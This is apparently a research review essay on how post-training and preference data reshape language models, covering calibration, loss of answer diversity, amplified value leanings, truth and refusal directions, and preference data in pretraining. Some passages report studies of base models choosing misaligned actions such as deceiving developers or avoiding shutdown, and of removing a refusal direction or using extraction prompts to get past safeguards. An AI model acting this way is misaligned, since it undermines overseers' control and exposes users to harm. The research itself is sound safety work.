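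The faithful-record view predicted that preference training would worsen calibration. A defender of the blend view can accept this result, because in the two-model proposal the preference-trained model is the shouldness model, whose outputs don't have to be accurate probabilities. But in that proposal the base model has to supply the probabilities, and it already does this well on short factual questions without any preference data.

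### From many answers to one

Post-training also reduces the variety of a model's answers. This matters to researchers who use language models to simulate survey respondents, because the simulated respondents need to disagree with one another. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested whether models can produce variety on request. They told GPT-4o, a post-trained model, to choose A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. It chose A all 200 times, and B all 200 times when they swapped the percentages. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of its replies. When they ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52% of them.

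To compare models, Jang and colleagues used the total variation distance between the requested distribution $P$ and the distribution $Q$ of the model's answers:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the two distributions share no outcomes. A model that always chooses A when asked for 70% A and 30% B gets (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. The table gives the average distance over five requests: a fair coin, a 70/30 split, an even split among five options, and two uneven splits among five options.

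| Model | Version | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Base | 0.236 |
| | After example answers | 0.321 |
| | After DPO | 0.411 |
| | After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.442 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Base | 0.203 |
| | After further pretraining (Coder) | 0.168 |
| | Post-trained (Instruct) | 0.540 |

The Coder version of Qwen2.5 was trained on trillions of additional tokens without instructions and sampled no worse than the base model, so additional training alone doesn't explain the decline. The decline can occur without preference data. In OLMo 2, training on example answers increased the distance by 0.085, and DPO then increased it by another 0.090. Because DPO was applied after that training, its figure doesn't show what it would do alone. Mistral 7B's distance rose from 0.20 to 0.45, and public descriptions of its post-training mention only supervised fine-tuning.

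*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tracked how much OLMo 2 models' story continuations varied, and found that each training stage's effect on this variety depended on the training recipe and the size of the model. In another set of models, a version of DPO that repeats the process with new comparisons avoided some of the loss of variety.

Jang and colleagues had given the base models three worked examples and the post-trained models a chat prompt, which could explain part of the gap. They therefore ran another test with the same prompt throughout, adding different fractions of the difference between the post-trained and base weights to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the distance was 0.198 with none of the difference added, 0.291 with half and 0.459 with all of it. Most of the decline therefore comes from the change in weights.

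The base models scored about as well as a program that ignored the instructions and chose every option equally often, which would score 0.18 on these five requests. A program that always gave the most likely option would score 0.54, the same as the post-trained Qwen2.5. The Mistral and Qwen base models came close to the 70/30 split, with distances of 0.03 and 0.08, but all the base models did badly on the uneven splits among five options. So the main effect of post-training here is to concentrate answers that the base models had spread too evenly. Llama 3.1 8B is a partial exception, because its post-trained version matched the 70/30 split better than its base version did, although it did worse on average.

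GPT-4o matched a distribution much better when it could describe the whole distribution at once. Its average distance from the stated distribution was 0.03 when it listed 20 outcomes or stated the probabilities, compared with 0.52 when it gave one outcome at a time. This test was easy because the prompt stated the distribution. A harder test used 100 questions from surveys of American adults, without giving the results. GPT-4o's estimates of how the public had answered were on average 0.22 from the real results, compared with 0.46 when it played 100 respondents one by one. When each combination of respondent and question was repeated 50 times, 57% of the combinations got the same answer every time.

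Knowledge of how opinions vary therefore remains in the post-trained model, but the model's individual answers no longer reflect it. This supports Wagner and Abend's advice to ask for frequencies explicitly. Base Llama 3.1 8B could also list outcomes in roughly the requested proportions, with distances of 0.01 to 0.17, so post-training didn't create the ability to describe a distribution.

Answers can become less varied without losing information. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found that the apparent loss of diversity in longer answers comes largely from post-trained models leaving out irrelevant material and combining in one answer what a base model would spread over several. This is a reasonable defence of less varied answers when one reply can include every useful tip, as with advice on fixing a tap. It doesn't apply when each reply has to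 be a single choice, as in a simulated survey.

### How a majority in the data becomes a leaning

If post-training favours the single most likely answer, a modest majority in the training data could become a strong leaning in the model. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this on three base models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B Base and OLMo 2 7B. They used survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, tended to give opposing answers. They then built 11 training sets in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps.

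Every model first learned from example answers. Some then went through DPO, some through GRPO, and some through both. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, samples several answers to each question (eight in these experiments) and scores each relative to the group's average. In the longer training sequences, the earlier stages used balanced data and the last used the uneven mixture.

Liu and colleagues measured how often a model's top answer matched one group rather than the other. If 70% of the training answers were Democratic and the model's top answer matched the Democrats' on 85% of questions, the amplification was 15 points. The table averages their results over the three models, three pairs of groups and eight uneven mixtures. The highest possible average is 25 points.

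| Training sequence | Questions covered in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| Example answers, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| Example answers, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| Example answers, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| Example answers, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

All five sequences amplified the majority on reworded questions from the training data. The leaning also spread to new questions, where it was usually weaker than the imbalance in the data. When the models learned to reason before answering, their leanings followed the mixture much more closely.

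Some of this amplification is unavoidable because the measure counts only a model's top answer. A model that gives the majority's answer a probability of 0.7 on every question, exactly as in the data, scores 100% agreement even though its probabilities are accurate. When Liu and colleagues compared full distributions of answers instead, amplification persisted but was smaller for every sequence, and it fell most for models trained only on example answers. With balanced data, those models spread their probability widely over the options, while models that had also been through DPO put most of it on one. So DPO concentrates probability, but much of the apparent amplification from example answers comes from the measure.

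Liu and colleagues then tried to remove leanings they had created. They started with 11 versions of Llama that had been trained on different mixtures of example answers. A second round of training on roughly balanced example answers brought every version to equal agreement, but DPO on balanced data left the versions close to where they had started.

The DPO loss explains the difference, because it measures how far a model has moved from a frozen copy of its starting point. Let $m$ be the change in the log-odds of a Democratic answer over a Republican one, and let $p$ be the share of pairs that prefer the Democratic answer. The average loss is

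$$-p \ln \sigma(\beta m) - (1-p)\ln \sigma(-\beta m)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. The loss is lowest when $\beta m = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which means

$$\text{new odds} = \text{starting odds} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With balanced data, the fraction is 1, so the odds stay the same however lopsided they were. The same formula explains why DPO amplifies a small majority. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1, so a 60% majority multiplies the odds of the majority's answer by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A model that starts with even odds would end up giving that answer a probability of 98%, while one that starts with odds of 1 to 999 against it would reach only about 5%. Supervised fine-tuning has no frozen reference point, so its loss is lowest when the model gives the Democratic answer a probability of $p$, wherever the model started.

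Real training stops before it reaches this minimum, but the results follow the same pattern. After DPO, a Llama model that began entirely on the Republican side stayed there when up to 60% of the answers in the data were Democratic, was roughly neutral at 70% and switched sides at 80%. After GRPO, it stayed on the Republican side even when every reward went to Democratic answers. GRPO can only reward answers that the model produces. If the model gives the other side's answer a probability of 0.1%, fewer than 1% of eight-answer batches will contain it, and GRPO has nothing to compare when all the answers in a batch are identical.

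If leanings from pretraining behave the same way, preference data that takes no side will leave them in place. That would fit the finding that reward models keep some of the leanings of the models they start from. These experiments don't test this directly, because the leanings that DPO preserved had come from example answers. Liu and colleagues couldn't measure the base models' own opinions, since before training those models chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions.

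A leaning can also affect answers that have nothing to do with opinions. Liu and colleagues had models with leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three datasets, including one of school mathematics, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models acquired the same leanings, even though the data contained no questions about opinions.

### Losing the ability to take the other side

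Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) found in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that one-sided training also weakens a model's ability to argue the other side when asked. With that ability, a model with a strong leaning could still be useful to everyone. They used everyday dilemmas in which each of two reasonable actions expresses a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism, and trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side at a time. They call the starting models "base", but at least GPT-4.1 mini had already been post-trained, and all three could follow instructions to take either side.

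The models soon chose the trained side on nearly every new question. With more training, they increasingly chose it even when the prompt told them to follow the opposite principle. This happened with supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO, and a weaker KL penalty made it worse. The models could follow the opposite principle for longer in free-form answers, so some could still argue for the other side in their own words after they had stopped choosing its option.

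A model might fail at this because it can no longer identify which answer fits the other principle, or because it can identify that answer but still gives a different one. Dierking and colleagues asked the models which answer expressed each principle, and found that most failures occurred because the models couldn't identify the matching answer. Training the models only on questions of this kind restored much of their ability to take the other side and left their default answers mostly unchanged. One-sided training can therefore damage a model's ability to identify which answer fits a principle, as well as change which answer it prefers. However, no commercial model has been trained in this way on one side of a single dispute.

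### The value axis

A signal connected with the model's own choices would help show what preference training does inside a model, and the direction described in *The Value Axis* is a candidate. Its name comes from reinforcement learning, where "value" means the reward that an agent can expect from its current position. A burglar whose plan is going well is in a high-value position in this sense, even though burglary is wrong.

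The researchers looked for this signal in Qwen3-8B, a post-trained model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 conversations for them in the style of Qwen. In each one, a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule and gets +1 or −1 for every attempt. For example, if the rule is to include a dash, the player discovers this after several failures and rewrites "I just ate a sandwich" as "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." The dash satisfies the rule, so success is assured for the words that follow. The value axis is the difference between Qwen's activations on the words after the rule is satisfied and the words before, averaged over all the conversations. It also separated words before and after success for 25 rules that the researchers had not used to build it, with an AUC above 0.95.

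The axis tracked Qwen's confidence on other tasks. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, activations along the axis were higher when Qwen later wrote that its answer was correct. They were lower in solutions that included phrases such as "Wait" or "I made a mistake", and they dropped just before the model changed its approach. They were also usually higher for correct programs than for versions the researchers had corrupted.

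Steering showed that the axis influences behaviour. Pushing the activations towards high value made Qwen more likely to say that an unfinished solution would succeed and less likely to backtrack. It also made Qwen write shorter programs with fewer comments. Pushing the activations towards low value had the opposite effects.

The researchers then used DPO to train 50 versions of Qwen to each prefer one word, such as "accordion" or "grapefruit". They showed each version a list of four or five items and measured its activations as each item appeared in its reply. The preferred word ranked highest on the value axis in 21% of trials before DPO, which is about chance, and in 36.2% after. The increase appeared in 44 of the 50 versions and carried over to ordinary sentences that contained the word. When the researchers instead trained ten versions to avoid a word, that word ranked lowest in 27.3%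 of trials, up from 21.9%.

The effect also appeared in programming. When a prompt asked a model to use its preferred word in function and variable names, the model wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as it had when the researchers steered it towards high value. Words the model had learned to avoid had the opposite effect, and other words had neither effect. Training a model to prefer the word "keyboard" can therefore make it write code as if it were more confident, although the word has no bearing on whether the code works.

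The researchers think the axis reflects how confident the model is in its own course of action, rather than how desirable the word seems to it. When the preferred word appeared in the user's message, before the model had committed to anything, DPO barely changed the word's ranking on the axis, from 19.3% to 20.2%. Steering the word towards high value at that point didn't make the model choose it more often. After DPO, the models chose the preferred word 88% of the time, up from 27%. This change is much larger than the one along the axis, which also suggests that the axis doesn't drive the choice.

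The same study found another direction, the "boundary axis", that may be closer to desirability. It comes from comparing whole paragraphs from before and after the first positive feedback. After DPO, preferred words ranked higher on this axis even in the user's message, and steering a word along it raised the rate at which Qwen chose that word from 37.7% to 44.1%. The researchers suggest that the axis represents how likely the user is to approve of something. This interpretation is tentative because they tested the boundary axis much less than the value axis.

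Most of these results are not evidence about base models. In the DPO experiments, "base" means Qwen3-8B after its ordinary post-training but before the extra DPO. Supervised fine-tuning on mathematics or science questions also raised activations along the axis for answers in the same field, so the axis isn't specific to preference training.

Only one experiment used the true base model, Qwen3-8B-Base. It scored 57,432 real user prompts at the point just before a reply would begin. In the post-trained model, prompts that asked it to extract information from a passage tended to score high, and politically sensitive prompts, such as "is Taiwan China?", tended to score low. The base model did not show these trends. Post-training therefore seems to teach a model which requests it can expect to handle well, although a base model might still track success along a different direction.

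### Facts, truth and refusal inside the model

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the true base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with the companies' own post-trained versions and with versions that other researchers had trained only on example answers.

They first looked for where each model stores facts. They gave the model a true sentence, "The city of Paris is in France", and saved its activations. They then gave it a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced the activations at a single layer and word with the saved ones. If the model's answer switched from "FALSE" to "TRUE", that place must carry some of the relevant knowledge. Repeating this for every layer and word produced a map. The maps for base and post-trained Llama were almost identical, with correlations from 0.98 to over 0.99 on all seven datasets.

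Activations from the base model also nearly always worked when inserted into the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. Post-training therefore seems to keep the old representations of facts usable while adding new ones that don't work in the base model.

Post-training changed the truth direction very little. Du and colleagues trained a probe on the base model and used it on the post-trained model's activations. For Llama, its accuracy on six datasets was within four percentage points of that of a probe trained on the post-trained model itself, and on three of the six it was higher. Steering with the base model's truth direction switched the post-trained model's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as effectively as steering with the post-trained model's own.

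This is good evidence that post-training doesn't create the signal, but the signal may represent the model's upcoming answer rather than truth in general. Each prompt showed four labelled examples and asked the model to label another statement, and the researchers read the activations just before it answered, when it may already have been about to write "TRUE". The statements were also simple and unambiguous, so the experiment doesn't show whether post-training changes how a model handles popular misconceptions.

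The results for refusal were different. In each model, Du and colleagues found a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They removed it to see whether the model would stop refusing harmful requests, and added it to see whether it would start refusing harmless ones. The table shows how often post-trained Llama refused.

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
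|---|---|---|
| No change to the model | 98% | 0% |
| Post-trained Llama | 1% | 100% |
| Llama trained on example answers | 36% | 98% |
| Base Llama | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the post-trained model. Base Llama already refused 21% of harmful requests, and adding its own refusal direction raised the share of harmless requests it refused from 1% to 59%. So the model had learned some form of refusal in pretraining, but post-training replaced it with a stronger form that uses a different direction. The direction from the version trained only on example answers, without preference training, had a large effect on the fully post-trained model. Preference training is therefore not necessary for most of this change.

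Du and colleagues also looked for the source of the change in confidence. Some neurons in a model's last layer make all its predictions more or less confident without changing their order. These neurons were largely the same in the base and post-trained models and had similar properties, so they can't explain why post-trained models are more confident. Jang and colleagues' experiment with fractions of the weight change shows that much of the loss of variety comes from the weights, but nobody has yet found which components are responsible.

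### What is rewritten, reweighted or left alone

If post-training mainly changes which of a model's possible answers it gives, a good prompt should get similar answers from the base model. Lake and colleagues tested this by giving base models example conversations and rough hints about the content of the reply. The base models' replies were then as similar to a post-trained model's replies as the post-trained model's replies were to each other. This suggests that the base model could already produce most of what an assistant says. But the hints helped, so the result doesn't show that a base model would give the same answers without them.

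According to Du and colleagues, Andrew Lee and others found in 2024 that DPO made a model less toxic without removing the components that promote toxic text. The model learned many small adjustments that bypassed them. Earlier political leanings can similarly survive later training. Liu and colleagues took Llama models whose last stage of training had turned a Republican leaning into a Democratic one, and halved the weight changes from that stage. The models went back to the Republican answer on an average of 59% of the questions where they had given the Democratic one. The old answers returned without any new data, though undoing half of a change should have some effect of this kind.

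On this evidence, post-training leaves the storage of facts and the direction for simple truths almost unchanged. It greatly changes the probabilities of different answers, which raises confidence and reduces variety. The parts it rewrites mostly concern the model's conduct as an assistant, such as when to refuse and its predictions of which requests it will handle well. Strong one-sided training can also damage a model's understanding of the opposing view. Most of these comparisons cover all of post-training, so they don't show how much of the change is due to preference data. DPO most clearly affects probabilities, strengthening small majorities and preserving existing leanings.

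This pattern is closest to what the separate-variables view predicted, because the output changes much more than the representation of truth does. The blend view predicted that preference training would begin to separate value from probability. None of these experiments found such a change, but they didn't test for one. A direct test would measure how much a probe for truth responds to pleasantness before and after DPO on the same base model.

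## What happens when preference data enters pretraining

The commenter who proposed separate models for probability and shouldness suspected that adding preference data after pretraining is too late, because the circuits for predicting text have already formed. Several groups have since added preference data during pretraining. Most of them wanted safer models and didn't study how probability relates to value, but their experiments give some idea of what changes when the data is added earlier.

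### Scoring the training text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained models from scratch for three tasks: avoiding offensive language, avoiding personal information such as phone numbers, and writing Python code that follows the language's style guide. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the training text. The scorer was a classifier trained on labelled comments for offensive language and a style checker for code, so human preferences entered only indirectly.

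The most successful method, conditional training, puts a label in front of each sentence. Suppose a sentence counts as good if the classifier gives it less than a 1% chance of being toxic. A restaurant review might then get these labels:

| Sentence | Chance of being toxic | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The soup arrived cold. | 0.2% | Good |
| Our waiter is a complete idiot. | 91% | Bad |
| We left before dessert. | 0.1% | Good |

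The model learns to predict the labels and the sentences together, using the ordinary pretraining loss. It therefore learns how both rude and polite reviewers write. A user gets polite text by starting the prompt with the good label.

Korbak and colleagues compared this with four other training objectives:

| Objective | Treatment of text with low scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Drops documents with a low average score | Large improvement, but a loss of general ability on two tasks |
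| Unlikelihood | Lowers the probability of its tokens | Large improvement on toxicity, slight on the other tasks |
| Reward-weighted regression | Gives it less weight in the loss | Slight improvement and a clear loss of ability |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Weights each token by how far the sentence's score exceeds the model's estimate | Much the same as reward weighting |

After ordinary pretraining, a model's samples had an average toxicity of 1.41%, according to the classifier. Conditional training cut this to 0.11%, and the resulting models were also slightly better at predicting the last word of a passage than ordinarily trained ones. But filtering did better than conditional training on code style, and most of the methods made models worse at writing working programs.

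Korbak and colleagues then tested whether feedback could be introduced later in training. They took ordinary models that were 50% or 90% of the way through training and used feedback only for the rest. In the test for personal information, the model trained with labels throughout produced 1.3 detected items per thousand characters of output. The model given feedback only in the last half produced 1.8, and the one given it only in the last tenth produced 2.3. The model trained with labels throughout was also more resistant to prompts written to extract such information. It leaked as much after ten rounds of attack as a fine-tuned model did after one.

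But a model that gets feedback from the start also gets more of it, so this comparison mixes the effects of timing and quantity. The models were also very small, with 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion training tokens, while Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 1,800 times as much text. They were never turned into assistants, so the study can't show whether the benefit survives post-training.

### Two distributions in one model

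Conditional training comes close to the proposed pair of models, because one network learns two distributions. Supplying the good label gives the text that the scorer prefers. Averaging over both labels, in proportion to how often the model predicts each, gives ordinary text. By Bayes' rule, for any stretch of text $x$,

$$\log P(x \mid \text{good}) - \log P(x) = \log P(\text{good} \mid x) - \log P(\text{good})$$

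So the preferred distribution is a shouldness distribution in which the value of a text is its chance of earning the good label, divided by the average chance. Suppose a review begins "The waiter was" and has three possible continuations:

| Continuation | Ordinary probability | Chance of good label | Probability given the good label | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lovely" | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.39 | +0.27 |
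| "slow" | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.59 | +0.17 |
| "an idiot" | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −2.72 |

"Slow" loses a little probability because some sentences that start this way turn rude later. The log-ratio is nearly the same for a lovely waiter and a slow one, since the scorer measures rudeness, not quality of service.

Using one network also caps the ratio, which can be huge for gibberish when two models are trained separately. With one network, the ordinary distribution is an average that includes the preferred one, so a sentence's ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the frequency of the good label. One of the researchers has said that only about the safest 5% of sentences got that label, which would make the limit 20, though gibberish could still reach it.

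Reward-weighted regression is even closer to the original idea, though Korbak and colleagues don't describe it that way. It multiplies each sentence's contribution to the loss by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the score. In theory, the resulting model gives each sentence a probability proportional to $P \times e^{R/\beta}$, the same optimum as preference training with a KL penalty. So they had, in effect, trained a probability model and a shouldness model from scratch on the same text. The shouldness model did poorly, possibly because the weights were too mild. With β = 1, a sentence that is certainly toxic still counts 37% as much as a harmless one.

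Neither method corrects for bias in what writers choose to report. A polite account of a plane crash gets the good label, and crashes still appear in the ordinary distribution far more often than they happen.

### Larger models and what survives post-training

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens of text. They scored web pages for harmfulness and rewrote many of the harmful ones to explain the danger. They turned the worst pages into moral lessons or conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. They also scattered a warning tag through harmful passages, so that when the trained model generates text, a search procedure can discard the continuations that the tag is most likely to follow.

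After safety training on example answers, all the versions refused nearly every harmful request. The differences between them returned after fine-tuning on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after this fine-tuning.

| Pretraining text | Success rate of harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
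| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Also refusals | 25.1% |
| Also moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Also warning tags | About 8% |

When pretraining was ordinary and only the later example answers had tags, the rate was about 30%. So the early data had an effect that later safety training didn't reproduce. But after pretraining, these models were trained only on example answers, with no preference training.

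For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI systems. Their test described a situation and offered an AI assistant two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI lowered this to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well, about 1% of the total, lowered it to 9%. The rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers had written no documents.

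They then trained every model on the same example answers and, using DPO, on the same 270,000 preference pairs. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. So the difference remained after one round of preference training, but the researchers didn't test reinforcement learning. They also trained each model only once, and average scores on ability tests fell by two to four points.

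These documents are news articles, research papers and stories that describe what AI systems do, and they contain no ratings. The model applies the descriptions when it predicts what an AI assistant would choose, so a claim about the world becomes something like a preference. This makes truth and value harder to separate in the training data, because the developers changed the model's values by giving it a flattering and partly invented account of how AI behaves.

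*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites Maini and colleagues, among others, for the general claim that behaviour learned in pretraining is harder to remove than behaviour learned later. The strongest evidence against relying on this claim comes from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), in which Baines, Bostock and colleagues used existing base models of up to 110 billion parameters. Before any post-training, they trained one group of models on documents about trading-ship dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another group on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned all the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice.

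When the motives later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about the charter, and chose profit 92% of the time if it had read about profit. Replacing just 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the other motive cut these figures to 13% and 46%. The first model had read 190 million tokens of text that included the charter documents. It mostly stopped following the charter, but it could still recite it, and its stated preference was for following rules over making a profit.

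Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect, even without conflicting examples. In another model that answered without reasoning first, text about the charter raised charter-following by 34 points after fine-tuning on example answers, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning.

The two sets of results are compatible. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned on mathematics, which doesn't train a model to change its conduct, whereas Baines and colleagues used examples that directly contradicted the earlier documents. Baines and colleagues also introduced those documents late, after ordinary pretraining, so their study doesn't rule out a more lasting effect from introducing them earlier.

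### Does an early start matter?

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* separates the effect of timing from the effect of quantity better than Korbak and colleagues could. It adds short comments to about 10% of documents. The comments are written in the first person as the assistant and based on a list of principles, so the model learns what people write from the documents and what the assistant values from the comments. Some models saw the comments throughout pretraining and others only in its final stage, but both groups trained on exactly the same tokens.

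In models with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens of text, the early start lowered the rate of risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas by 19 points compared with the late start. The early-start models also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among their values, while the others put learning and creativity first. In smaller models, the gap in risky choices was only about 4 points. The late start worked at least as well for resisting attempts to extract harmful answers.

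The advantage on the dilemmas appeared only when the example answers in post-training were written in the same voice as the comments. Further training on chemistry text weakened the values of all the models, but those pretrained on the comments kept their advantage. Nobody has yet tested whether they would keep it after reinforcement learning.

Other studies favour different times. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) started the methods of Maini and colleagues at the beginning of pretraining, after 20%, after 60%, or not at all. Models were usually safest with a start after 20% or 60% under ordinary sampling, but with a start at the beginning under the search procedure that relies on warning tags. Starting earlier also meant more safety data, but more data didn't consistently make models safer. Tice and colleagues found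 that adding their documents only in the last 1% of base-model training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. After post-training, the models made misaligned choices 15.2% and 13.2% of the time, respectively.

Sam and colleagues found that the earlier the methods started, the better a linear probe could tell safe text from harmful text, especially when the data included warning tags. This result is the most relevant to the commenter's idea about circuits, because it shows that timing changes what a model represents as well as what it writes. The finding is partly circular, because the tags and the probe's labels follow much the same standard, and a model that learns to predict the tags will naturally represent that standard. It also covers only harmfulness, while the commenter's prediction was about separating value from probability.

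### Losing knowledge of what people dislike

The simplest way to put preferences into pretraining is to delete the text people don't want. This works best for keeping knowledge out of a model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text on biology that could help someone make a weapon, then pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The stricter version of the filter removed about 8% of documents. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge, while safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Unrelated abilities didn't suffer. However, the models could still use the dangerous information when it was in the prompt.

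Filtering works less well for preventing bad behaviour, because a model needs some knowledge of rudeness or cruelty to avoid it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that removing toxic text made models less likely to write it, but also worse at recognising it. This may be why training on only the safest pages made Maini and colleagues' models easier to misuse.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the opposite approach. They trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, up to a quarter of the total. The base models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text rose. But probes identified toxicity slightly more accurately in the model with the most 4chan text than in the one with none, and some of that model's components detected toxicity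 especially well. When the researchers steered the models away from toxicity, those trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text became less toxic than those trained on none.

Labels and comments address this objection better than filtering does, because the model still learns to predict the disliked text. A smaller version of the persona experiment kept the comments on harmful documents but did not train the model to predict the documents themselves. Most of the gain in following the principles disappeared. A model apparently learns more from a judgement when it also learns to predict the text being judged.

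A clear internal signal for harm is also a weakness, because an attacker can look for it and remove it. When the researchers deleted the direction associated with refusal, all their models became easy to misuse, and safety fell most in those trained with comments. Their values in the moral dilemmas were less affected. Conditional training also lets anyone who can supply the bad label easily request undesirable text, unless the developer disables the label before release.

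Another objection, a practical one, is that developers who change their minds about what is good would have to repeat the most expensive stage of training. Korbak and colleagues reply that the scorer can be much smaller than the model, so rating the text takes little compute, but the model would still have to be retrained. The late additions tested by Tice and colleagues are a better answer, if they prove robust.

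### Giving preference its own part of the network

No published study seems to have trained matched probability and shouldness models from scratch and compared their circuits. Korbak and colleagues had a suitable pair but mainly compared the models' outputs and their performance after fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues released models that differ only in their training text about AI, and suggest that others compare the models' internals.

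Developers could try to create separate circuits instead of waiting to see whether they form. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to choose which parts of a network learn from which data. Training normally sends a correction signal, the gradient, back through the whole network. Gradient routing blocks that signal in chosen places for chosen examples. In one test, whenever a model had to predict the word "California", the researchers let the signal through only one of the many numbers in its activations across 13 layers. Afterwards, that number also responded to related words they hadn't routed, such as "Sacramento", and increasing it made the model write about California.

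Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related material "absorption". Absorption would be useful for preferences, because nobody can label every sentence that expresses approval. Later versions change where the training signal stops. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) blocks updates to the weights directly, which interferes less with the rest of the network. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) routes behaviour that a detector flags during reinforcement learning into a removable add-on.

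*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the version closest to the two-model proposal. Its network has one large core and several small modules, each for a topic such as virology or cybersecurity. A module runs and learns mainly on text about its own topic, and deleting it after training removes most of what the model knows about that topic. In a test with children's stories, one such network closely imitated five separate models trained on different selections of topics. The method worked for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

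A similar network could have a core for ordinary text and a module for preference data. Its output would serve as P with the module off and as Q with the module on, and researchers would know where to look for the difference. But approval and disapproval run through nearly all writing, unlike virology, which appears in identifiable documents, so the core would learn a good deal about value anyway. Roland and colleagues also trained the core on part of each module's text, because a module learns its topic less well if the core is never trained on it. Doing the same with preference data would put some of the raters' preferences into the core, which is meant to hold only probability.
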